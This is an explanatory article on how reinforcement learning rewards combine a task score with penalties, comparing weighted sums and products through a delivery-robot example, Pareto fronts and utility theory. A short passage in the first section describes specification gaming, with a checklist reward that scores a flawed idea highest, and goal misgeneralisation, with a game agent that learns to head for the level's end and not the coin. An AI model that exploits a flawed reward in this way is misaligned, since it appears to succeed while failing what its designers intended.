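# Adding or multiplying: how penalties are combined with task reward in reinforcement learning, and what the agent then optimises

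## What a reinforcement learning agent maximises when it has several objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk and carry things, to control machinery, and to improve the answers of language models. The score is a single number, but its designers nearly always want several things at once. A delivery robot, for example, should deliver the parcel quickly, save battery and avoid running into anyone. The designers therefore need a formula that combines several scores into one. They can add the scores or multiply them, among other options, and different formulas can favour different behaviour.

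### Policy, reward and return

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single delivery round, though some tasks have no natural end.

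Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over the steps to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Rewards after the end of an episode count as zero. Only the immediate reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and distant rewards matter almost as much as near ones when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the agent in effect looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is about 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. With that discount factor, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of what it would count for now, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, training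 tries to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many possible episodes.

Even very simple rewards tend to combine more than one objective. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent moving about a grid, with a reward of +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching any other square. The agent's return depends both on whether it reaches the goal and on how quickly. Without discounting, a route that arrives on the fourth move has a return of 7, and a route that arrives on the tenth has a return of 1.

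### Why several objectives become one number

Each objective could have its own return. The delivery robot would then have one for deliveries and another for energy, and the designer would compare policies by their lists of returns. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a single return can order any two policies, but a list leaves many pairs unordered because one policy does better on deliveries and the other on energy. Until someone adds information about priorities, there may be no best policy, and an ordinary learning algorithm has no definite quantity to maximise.

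Adding the rewards together with fixed weights is also convenient, because the result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and existing algorithms work unchanged. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) spells out this equivalence. The alternative is to compute a range of policies, one for each sensible compromise between the objectives, and let somebody choose afterwards. *MORL-A2C* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to recommendations, describes that as typically infeasible for large catalogues and calls a single policy trained on a single combined reward the predominant practical alternative.

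A single reward can combine many objectives. *HLO-AMP* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk and handle objects using a sum of eleven terms. One is the task reward, the score for doing the job, with a weight of 10. Another is a constant bonus at every step, with a weight of 5, to discourage behaviour that ends the episode early. The other nine are penalties, which lower the reward for things such as slipping feet, jerky commands and contact forces above 6,000 newtons. The weights range from 10 to 0.0005, with the smallest applied to squared joint torque. Squared torques can be large numbers, so a term with a small weight can still matter, and the robot's priorities can't be worked out from the weights alone.

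Designers mostly find such weights by trial and error. They assign numbers, train the agent, watch it, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process, because designers see only the few formulas they try and can't easily predict the effect of a change. Doubling the reward for a power station's output, for example, may not double the output. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, where the controller has to engage the clutch both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one combined reward and got acceptable results, but it could not have shown whether better policies existed. The later study tried several formulas for combining the two aims, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original.

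There is also a theoretical defence of the single number. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what someone's preferences must be like for this to be true. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

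- The preferences must give a verdict on any two prospects, even if the verdict is indifference.
- They must not run in a circle.
- Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both options must leave the preference between them unchanged.
- For any good, middling and bad outcome, there must be some gamble between the good and the bad that is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that adding the same step to the start of two possible histories must scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount. A reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

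Real preferences can violate these axioms. A designer might refuse to accept any chance of an injury, however small, for any number of extra parcels. No gamble between "more parcels" and "an injury" would then be exactly as good as "fewer parcels, nobody hurt", so the fourth axiom fails. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use strict priorities like this as one argument for keeping rewards as lists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that a scalar reward can encode only goals whose values are comparable and share a common measure.

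If a designer's preferences satisfy all five conditions, the theorem guarantees that some scalar reward fits the goal. The designer still has to find that reward, which may not be a weighted sum of the scores they can measure.

### Composition rules and the Pareto front

The formula that turns several scores into the single reward used in training is the composition rule; much of the literature calls it scalarisation. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, a weighted sum multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results,

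$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

while a product reward multiplies the scores together,

$$r = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n.$$

Working systems mix addition and multiplication. In *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a small walking robot is a weighted sum of sixteen terms, and one of these, the gait term, is a product of six factors. If any factor falls to zero, the robot loses the whole gait term but keeps the other fifteen. Other rules switch between formulas. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to write research ideas, scores each idea against a checklist, and the number of important items passed determines which items count towards the reward.

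Some policies can be compared without a composition rule. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so improving on one of them in any objective means doing worse in another. A sensible composition rule should pick a policy from the front, but rules differ in which one they pick.

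### A delivery robot with three plans

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three plans, and each plan gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for the task and one for economy. An economy score of 1 means the robot used no energy.

| Plan | Task | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Idle | 0 | 1.0 |

Under Sprint, the agent does the whole job and drains most of the battery. Under Idle, it never leaves the dock. All three plans are on the Pareto front, and Idle is there because no other plan uses as little energy. A fourth plan that scored 0.5 on both objectives would not be on the front, because Steady scores higher on both.

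For the same robot and the same plans, the best plan depends on how the task and economy scores are combined. With a weighted sum, Sprint comes first when nearly all the weight is on the task, Steady when the weights are roughly equal, and Idle when nearly all the weight is on economy. Each change of plan happens at a definite weight. With a product, Steady also comes first, and Idle comes last because its task score of zero makes the product zero despite its perfect economy score. With a hard limit that requires an economy score of at least 0.7, only Idle is left.

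The economy score restates the energy penalty as 1 minus the share of energy used, so that higher is better. In a weighted sum, adding half the economy score ranks the plans the same way as subtracting half the energy used, because the two totals differ by the same constant for every plan. The restatement does matter in a product, where multiplying the task score by the energy used would put Sprint first because of its high energy use.

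### Three questions about a reward

A trained robot that stays at its dock has failed. This could be because Idle scores highest under the reward, in which case training worked, or because Sprint scores highest and training didn't find it. It helps to ask separately which behaviour is best under the reward, whether training finds that behaviour, and whether it is what the designer wanted.

The best behaviour under a reward depends on how penalties are combined with the task reward and on what is possible in the environment, not on the learning algorithm. With only three plans to compare, anyone can work it out on paper.

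Training may not find the highest-scoring policy, so this has to be tested. A robot that cannot yet steer uses energy without delivering anything, so its early attempts can score worse than staying put, and it may settle on Idle even though Sprint would score higher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) cites earlier work in which agents trained directly on a reward with many terms ended in local optima (policies that no small change improves) and results depended heavily on the individual weights.

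In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured how much objectives interfere with each other during training on simulated control tasks. In 36 to 53% of training steps, the policy change that would have helped one objective opposed the change that would have helped another. They also measured the effect on the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than the average alternative and which sets the size and direction of each training update. Combining the objectives early in the calculation removed 60 to 65% of the advantage's total magnitude, because gains on one objective cancelled losses on another. Some of that cancellation is legitimate, because if an action gains on deliveries exactly what it loses on energy, at the chosen weights, the robot has no reason to take it more often. Their own method, which keeps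 the objectives separate until late in each update and still uses ordinary linear weights, found wider and better sets of compromises than earlier methods did, which is stronger evidence that combining early does harm.

A reward can also have a clear best behaviour that nobody wants. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that every term in a reward creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten type of failure can produce high returns without success at the task. The checklist rule in *EvoIdeator* is an example. Its checklist has nine pass-or-fail items, five of them primary. If an idea passes at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items passed; otherwise it is the number of all items passed. The stated purpose is to stop the secondary items from diluting the primary ones. Taken literally,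 though, the formula gives 5 to an idea that passes every primary item, and 7, the highest possible reward, to an idea that fails two primary items and passes all four secondary ones. A model might never discover this in training.

Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, meaning that the agent does well by a flawed specification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, where the agent learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and produces undesired behaviour in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was closely associated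 with the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end of the level. The reward had a single, correct objective, so choosing between adding and multiplying would not have helped.

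## Adding penalties: a fixed exchange rate between objectives

Suppose the delivery robot's score is its task score plus $w$ times its economy score. If economy rises by 0.1, the total rises by $0.1w$, so the robot can give up $0.1w$ of its task score and end with the same total. The exchange rate, which is how much of one objective the agent will give up for one more unit of another, is therefore $w$ units of task for each unit of economy, whatever its current task and economy scores.

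The same is true with any number of objectives. If two scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ change while the weighted sum stays the same, then

$$w_i \,\Delta r_i + w_j \,\Delta r_j = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta r_j = -\frac{w_i}{w_j}\,\Delta r_i.$$

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling all of them doesn't change which policies are best. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that giving the agent the same extra reward at every step doesn't change the best policies either. This holds in a process that never ends, because every policy collects the extra reward for equally long. It can fail when the agent's actions determine how long an episode lasts.

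The ratio also depends on the units of the scores, as with the humanoid robot's torque penalty. With a weight of 0.01, the energy penalty is at most 0.01 if energy runs from 0 to 1, but can reach 10,000 if energy runs to a million joules.

Adding has a further convenience. The expected return of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected returns:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^{\text{task}}_t + w\, r^{\text{econ}}_t\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{task}}_t\Big] + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\text{econ}}_t\Big].$$

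Adding the scores at every step gives the same best policy as averaging each objective over many episodes and adding the averages at the end. Most other ways of combining scores lack this property.

### The three plans at different weights

Sprint scores 1.0 on the task and 0.1 on economy, Steady scores 0.6 on both, and Idle scores 0 and 1.0. Their totals at three different weights are:

| Weight on economy | Sprint | Steady | Idle |
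|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

The weight $w$ is the exchange rate: how many units of task one unit of economy is worth. Moving from Sprint to Steady loses 0.4 of task and gains 0.5 of economy, which raises the total when $w$ is above 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Moving from Steady to Idle loses 0.6 of task and gains 0.4 of economy, which raises the total when $w$ is above 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. So Sprint has the highest total for $w$ below 0.8, Steady between 0.8 and 1.5, and Idle above 1.5.

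At a weight of 2, the highest-scoring robot delivers nothing. It gains 0.4 of economy over Steady, which counts for 0.8 and more than offsets the loss of Steady's entire task score. The weight might have seemed sensible to a designer who compared two busy robots and preferred one that did 90% of the job with an economy of 0.3 to one that did the full job with an economy of 0.2. But the weighted sum applies the same exchange rate at every level of task score, even when the robot gives up its last parcel.

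Behaviour also changes in jumps as the weight increases. Raising $w$ from 0.81 to 1.49 does not change behaviour, but raising it further to 1.51 stops all deliveries. These jumps are one reason designers who tune weights by trial and error find the results hard to predict.

### Plans that no weight selects

Now suppose Steady is a little worse and scores 0.45 on both objectives. It is still on the Pareto front, since Sprint has a lower economy score and Idle a lower task score. To beat Sprint, it needs

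$$0.45 + 0.45w > 1 + 0.1w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > 1.57,$$

and to beat Idle it needs

$$0.45 + 0.45w > w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w < 0.82.$$

No weight meets both conditions, so a designer can't get the balanced plan, Steady, by adjusting $w$. As $w$ rises, the highest-scoring plan changes directly from Sprint to Idle at $w = 1/0.9$, or about 1.11. At that weight, Sprint and Idle both score 1.11 and Steady scores 0.95.

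Plotting each plan as a point, with task score across and economy up, shows why. All the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and a higher total moves the line outwards without changing its slope. The winning plan is the last point the line touches. The line always leaves the points at a corner or along a straight side of their convex hull, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The original Steady forms a corner of the hull, but the weakened one lies behind the straight side from Sprint to Idle, so the line never touches it last. At a task score of 0.45, that side is at an economy of 0.595, so Steady would need more than that to be selectable.

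*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives another example with three policies, all on the Pareto front, in which a weighted sum can select only two but the weighted Chebyshev rule can select all three. The Chebyshev rule selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the robot's ideal point is a score of 1 on both objectives and the two weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 0.9 for Sprint, 1.0 for Idle and 0.55 for the weakened Steady, so the rule selects Steady.

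Dents can also hide the one policy that somebody wants. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020), a trader carries a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. Each leg has a slow safe route, a faster route with pirates, and a teleporter that is instant but fails 15% of the time. The trader wants the quickest plan that succeeds at least 88% of the time. Of the nine fixed plans, the one that meets this goal is to take the pirate route out and the safe route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

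With a weighted sum, the trader has to value success in units of time, and no value makes the wanted plan score highest. Teleporting out and taking the safe route back succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units, so the wanted plan beats it only if certain success is worth more than 120 units of time. Taking the safe route both ways always succeeds and takes 22 units, so the wanted plan beats that only if certain success is worth less than 75 units.

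Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the effect in a small game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away, and the agent loses a point for each step. This gives ten optimal outcomes, which form a front that curves inwards. They trained a separate agent for 400,000 steps with each of 11 weightings, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum found two of the ten outcomes, the nearest treasure and the furthest. An algorithm that keeps a set of undominated options during learning, and so needs no weights, found nine.

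The Chebyshev rule found only three of the ten outcomes, although its geometry doesn't rule out the other seven, so training rather than the shape of the front must explain some of the missing outcomes in this experiment. The geometry alone can explain the weighted sum's result. Hypervolume, a common summary measure of the size of the region that the discovered outcomes dominate, barely reflected the problem. It was 778 for the weighted sum and 802 for the complete front, because two outcomes at opposite ends cover most of the region between them. In a second game with three objectives, the weighted sum found more outcomes than the Chebyshev rule did, so a rule that can reach dents isn't always better in practice.

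### Mixing plans at random

The robot can do better than the weakened Steady by mixing plans. If it tosses a fair coin each morning and follows Sprint on heads and Idle on tails, it averages 0.5 for the task and 0.55 for economy, which beats the weakened Steady on both objectives. Other proportions let it reach any point on the straight line between Sprint and Idle, so a plan in the dent is always worse on average than some mixture. Once mixtures are allowed, the weakened Steady isn't on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

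The trader can do the same. Vamplew and colleagues calculate that teleporting out 65% of the time, taking the safe route out otherwise, and always taking the safe route back succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. This is safer and faster than the fixed plan the trader wanted. They caution that for many problems a consistent outcome may be preferable to one that varies so widely.

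A robot can also randomise during an episode. A stationary policy chooses each action based only on the current state, and it can choose at random, with fixed probabilities for each state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that, for a discounted process with finitely many states and actions and no fixed end, the set of returns these policies can achieve is convex. This means that for any two stationary policies and any proportions, some stationary policy has exactly the blended returns. Researchers had long believed that the set was not convex.

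Lu and colleagues prove this by tracing how returns move as the policy changes, and they also connect it to an older argument, which is easier to follow. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. The return on objective $i$ is then

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

Averaging the counts of two policies also averages each of their returns. An agent that picks actions in each state in proportion to the averaged counts will reproduce those counts, so there is a stationary policy whose returns are halfway between those of the two policies. The same argument works for any other weighted average.

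Every policy on this Pareto front is therefore optimal for some set of weights. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) describe the convex hull limit but use a weighted sum anyway, citing the theorem as their reason. They train one network that takes the weights as input and produces a robot controller suited to them. Their method had the best overall results of the three compared on seven simulated control problems.

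The theorem is less helpful than it seems, though, when a designer wants a particular compromise. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the achievable returns form a flat-sided solid whose corners all come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Almost every choice of weights selects a corner. For the robot, the corners on the front are Sprint and Idle. The best policy is pure Sprint at $w = 1.11$ and pure Idle at $w = 1.12$. At exactly $1/0.9$, Sprint, Idle and every mixture of them tie, so training could produce any proportions, and no weight makes an even split the only best policy.

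The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose is to add a small bonus for randomness, in the form of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choice is. The bonus rounds off the flat sides, so each weight has a single best policy and that policy changes smoothly with the weight. Suppose the robot chooses only between Sprint and Idle, and its score includes 0.1 times the entropy of that choice. The best probability of Sprint is then

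$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 - 0.9w)/0.1}},$$

which is 73% at $w = 1$, 50% at $w = 1/0.9$ and 31% at $w = 1.2$. Without the bonus it would be 100% at the first of these weights and 0% at the last.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated walking and running tasks, training each method five times. Their algorithm scored higher than earlier ones based on weighted sums on all four tasks, and its results varied much less between runs than those of its closest competitor. The bonus has a drawback, because it rewards something that isn't part of the intended objective. On the hopping task, a larger bonus made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at the largest size they tried.

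Two obstacles remain in practice. First, the theorem covers every stationary policy in a finite process, but many robot controllers draw each movement from a bell curve around one preferred movement. A single bell curve can't represent sprinting half the time and staying put the other half, so dents may persist for such controllers. Second, people may not accept a randomised policy. Grand-Clément gives the example of healthcare, where it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator helped choose a patient's treatment. If only deterministic policies are acceptable, the convex hull limit applies in full.

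Even so, the hull may not be the main obstacle in large problems. Ambadkar and colleagues' method uses ordinary linear weights and outperformed earlier methods. It applies the weights late in each update and pushes the network to behave differently under different weights. A single network trained this way did better than collections of up to 200 separately trained networks. A weighted sum could therefore have reached some of the compromises that earlier methods missed, but training failed to find them.

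### How behaviour responds to the weight in experiments

With three known plans, anyone can calculate the weights at which the best plan changes. In a few realistic problems, a similar calculation is possible. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians with a penalty for energy and a reward for getting closer to their goal. A person uses about $2.23 + 1.26v^2$ joules per second for each kilogram of body weight when walking at $v$ metres per second, and 2.23 when standing still. If each metre of progress earns a reward of $c$, then walking earns more per second than standing when

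$$cv - 1.26v^2 > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > 1.26v.$$

Walking uses the least energy per metre at $\sqrt{2.23/1.26}$, or about 1.33 metres per second. Walking at that speed earns more reward than standing still only if a metre of progress is worth more than 1.68 joules per kilogram. This compares only reward per second and leaves out the benefit of arriving, which ends the energy penalty.

For more complicated bodies, researchers have to train a new agent for each weight. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Makes a Model Breathe?* with a simulated human arm driven by 26 muscles. The arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one that matches the colour on a display. Its reward is a weighted sum of a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the distance between finger and button, and a penalty for effort. The researchers trained 60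 policies. With a very large effort weight, the arm didn't move. As they lowered the weight, it pressed one button, then several, then all four. At still lower weights, it began to fumble the red button.

A larger, later study, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 500 policies, each of which could take 12 to 72 hours. It varied the effort weight in nine steps from 0.05 to 20 while holding the bonus weight at 8 and the distance weight at 1. It also compared four definitions of effort. One penalises only the strength of the muscle commands, and the other three also penalise things such as jerky movement or sudden changes in the turning force at the joints.

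| Effort weight | Effect on the button task |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | The arm sometimes settles into clumsy movements, such as repeated failed attempts at the red button |
| From about 2, depending on the definition of effort | Success rates tend to fall and completion times to rise |
| Above 10 | With three of the four definitions, the arm fails the task or presses only the button nearest its starting position |

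The penalty on muscle commands alone was the least sensitive to a badly chosen weight. Lighter penalties didn't reliably make the arm faster. Completion time is less informative than success rate here, because the researchers recorded every failed attempt as four seconds, so the average time rises when the success rate falls.

The buttons drop out in the order a fixed exchange rate would predict. Every button earns the same bonus, but distant buttons take more effort to reach, so they should stop being worthwhile first as the weight on the effort penalty increases. However, the experiments can't fully rule out a failure of training as the cause. When Selder and colleagues removed the distance penalty and kept only the bonus and the effort penalty, the arm didn't move at all on the button task. With the bonus alone, it reliably pressed only one of the four buttons, even though pressing all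 four would have earned more reward. Like the delivery robot that can't yet steer, an arm that hasn't learned to press buttons may learn to keep still even when pressing them would earn more reward.

The bonus weight also hardly mattered over a wide range. With no effort penalty, every weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate, while at 0.25 the arm mostly approached the buttons without pressing them. The robot's behaviour similarly stayed unchanged for long stretches between jumps. They advise starting without an effort penalty and adding one only if the movement is unstable. If the arm then stops approaching its target, the designer should lower the effort weight or raise the distance weight.

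### When adding is the right rule

Adding is right when the value of an improvement in one objective doesn't depend on the level of the other. Economists have worked out exact conditions for this, but the designer can do a rough check by asking how much task performance they would give up for 0.1 more economy, first when the robot is delivering everything and then when it is delivering almost nothing. If the answers are the same, a weighted sum describes their preferences.

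Objectives measured in money often pass this check. If a courier company earns a fixed fee per parcel and pays a fixed price per unit of electricity, its profit is the fees minus the electricity bill, however many parcels it delivers. The weights are the fee and the price, so they need no tuning. If electricity becomes so expensive that every trip loses money, Idle is the correct choice and has the highest weighted sum. But if a contract required the company to serve its customers, battery saved by a robot that never leaves its dock would be worth very little, and the exchange rate would have to change as deliveries fell.

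Fairness fails the check too. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) that systems serving several users need nonlinear formulas such as Nash social welfare, which multiplies the users' benefits together. A sum with equal weights scores ten parcels for one street and none for another the same as five for each. Changing the weights only makes one street count for more than the other. The trader's requirement of 88% success isn't additive either, because an extra percentage point is worth a great deal just below the threshold and nothing above it.

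A weighted sum can be a good approximation even when the exchange rate varies, provided the agent's behaviour stays within a narrow range, because any smoothly varying rate is nearly constant over small changes. A designer who would swap task for economy one for one near Steady could therefore set $w = 1$, and the agent would choose Steady from the original three plans. With the weakened Steady, the agent would instead choose Sprint, which has an economy score of only 0.1, and the designer might no longer accept a one-for-one swap there.

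## Multiplying scores: every objective must be met at once

A designer who wants saved battery to be worth less when the robot delivers less can multiply the two scores instead of adding them. Write $x$ for the robot's task score and $y$ for its economy score, both from 0 to 1, so that the reward is $R = xy$. Small changes in the scores then change the reward by about

$$\Delta R \approx y\,\Delta x + x\,\Delta y.$$

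An extra unit of economy is worth $x$, the current task score. Raising economy by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward if the robot delivers everything, 0.01 if it delivers a tenth of its parcels, and nothing if it stays at its dock. With more than two scores, the slope of the reward with respect to one score is the product of all the others:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Setting $\Delta R$ to zero gives the exchange rate, $x/y$, which is the number of units of task the robot can give up for each extra unit of economy. This rate is 10 under Sprint, 1 under Steady and 0 under Idle, whereas in a weighted sum it is $w$ for all three plans. In a product, a 1% rise in one score offsets a fall of about 1% in another, whatever their levels.

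A score of zero therefore makes the whole reward zero, as it did for Idle, however high the other scores are. This can make learning harder. If two scores are zero, an agent that happens to improve only one of them sees no change in its reward. In a weighted sum, each improvement would raise the reward by itself.

### Exponents as weights

Multiplying one of the scores by a constant has no effect on which plan is best. If the designer doubles every economy score, all the products double and their order stays the same. To make economy matter more or less, the designer has to raise it to a power:

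$$R = x \, y^k.$$

The exchange rate is then $kx/y$, so the exponent $k$ does the job that a weight does in a sum. The three plans score as follows:

| Exponent on economy | Sprint | Steady | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0 |

Sprint beats Steady when

$$0.1^k > 0.6 \times 0.6^k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < \frac{\ln(1/0.6)}{\ln 6} \approx 0.285.$$

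Steady scores highest for every larger exponent, and Idle never does. But in the weighted sum, Idle scores highest once the weight on economy passes 1.5.

Multiplying the scores fully protects against idleness only when the task score is exactly zero. A fourth plan that delivers one parcel in a hundred, for a task score of 0.01 and an economy score of 0.99, would beat Steady once $k$ is above about 8.2. A designer who sets the exponent that high will get a robot that does almost nothing, although this takes a much more extreme setting than it did with the sum.

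A product can also select the weakened Steady, which scores 0.45 on both objectives and which no weighted sum could select. With $k = 1$, its product is 0.20, compared with 0.10 for Sprint and 0 for Idle. On the plot of task against economy, points with the same product lie on a curve that bends towards the origin, so it can reach into a dent where a straight line can't.

### Meeting both objectives on the same day

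When the outcome involves chance, the average of a product depends on more than the averages of its parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[xy] = \mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y] + \mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two scores tend to be high at the same time and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A sum has no such term, so multiplying, unlike adding, rewards the robot for doing well on both objectives at once as well as for a high average on each.

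The robot that tosses a coin each morning between Sprint and Idle averages 0.5 for the task and 0.55 for economy, and the product of those averages is 0.275. But its daily product is 0.1 on Sprint days and 0 on Idle days, which averages only 0.05. The difference, −0.225, is the covariance of the two scores. The weakened Steady has a product of 0.20 every day, so it beats the coin toss on average daily product, even though the coin toss has a higher average score for both task and economy.

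Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give a starker case. One plan fully achieves one of two objectives, with equal chances of either, and fails completely at the other. It averages 1/2 on both objectives, but its expected product is 0. A second plan does the same half the time and otherwise scores 1/3 on both objectives. Its averages are lower, at 5/12, but its expected product is higher, at 1/18. They prove that such reversals can't happen if the scores vary independently within each plan, because the covariance is then zero and a plan with better averages on every objective has the higher expected product.

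Rewarding good scores for coming together has an odd side effect. The three robots below all average 0.5 on both objectives.

| Robot's daily scores | Average product | Average square root of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on both, every day | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 on both on half the days, 0 on both on the others | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 on one and 0 on the other, alternating | 0 | 0 |

The plain product gives the highest score to the robot that fails completely on half its days. Taking the square root of each day's product, which gives the geometric mean of the two scores, removes this bias towards all-or-nothing behaviour, and the first two robots tie. The geometric mean ranks fixed outcomes in the same order as the product, so the choice between them matters only when outcomes vary.

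### Preferences that fit a product

Decision theorists have worked out when a person's preferences fit a sum or a product. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that the person prefers the gamble with the highest expected number. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) surveys the main results. The central condition is utility independence. One objective is utility independent of another if the person's choices between gambles on the first don't depend on the level of the second. For example, suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed task score of 0.6 to an even chance of 0 or 1. If task score is utility independent of economy, the designer has this preference whether the robot's economy is good or bad.

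If each of two objectives is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have the form

$$u = a\,u_x + b\,u_y + (1 - a - b)\,u_x u_y,$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the utilities of the separate scores, each scaled from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ is how good it is to have a perfect task score with the worst economy, and $b$ is how good it is to have perfect economy with the worst task score. If $a + b = 1$, the last term disappears and the utility is a weighted sum.

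For three or more objectives, Keeney needs two conditions. One objective must be utility independent of all the rest, and the trade-offs between it and each other objective must not depend on the levels of the remaining ones. The utility is then either a weighted sum or, in the notation used here,

$$1 + c\,u = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + c\,a_i u_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the utility of doing perfectly on objective $i$ and as badly as possible on the others. The constant $c$ isn't free, because perfect scores on everything must give a utility of 1. If the $a_i$ add up to 1, the utility is a weighted sum, and otherwise it has this multiplicative form. When they add up to less than 1, $c$ is positive, and an improvement in one objective is worth more when the others are going well.

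*Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) notes that a single question can distinguish the two forms. The designer could say which they prefer: a robot that gets everything right on half its days and everything wrong on the others, or a robot that gets exactly one thing right each day. A designer with additive preferences is indifferent, because the averages are the same. If the designer prefers the first robot, $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1.

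These checks can work with people who have no mathematical training. Keeney tried them with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that expired unused. The nurse's preferences passed the independence checks, and the resulting utility function seemed to represent them reasonably well.

Keeney's multiplicative form is broader than a plain product because it can also include sums. A plain product requires both $a$ and $b$ to be zero, so if the delivery robot delivered every parcel with the worst possible economy, the result would be worth no more than delivering nothing. Many designers would accept that a zero score on the task makes the total zero, but not that a zero score on economy does.

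A result from medicine shows how to give only one objective a veto. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply years of life by a score for health quality. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) proves that a person's preferences fit this formula if and only if they meet two conditions. The person must value a gamble on length of life at its average number of years, and must be indifferent between all states of health when they last zero years. The second condition is hard to dispute, because zero years in good health are the same as zero years in bad health.

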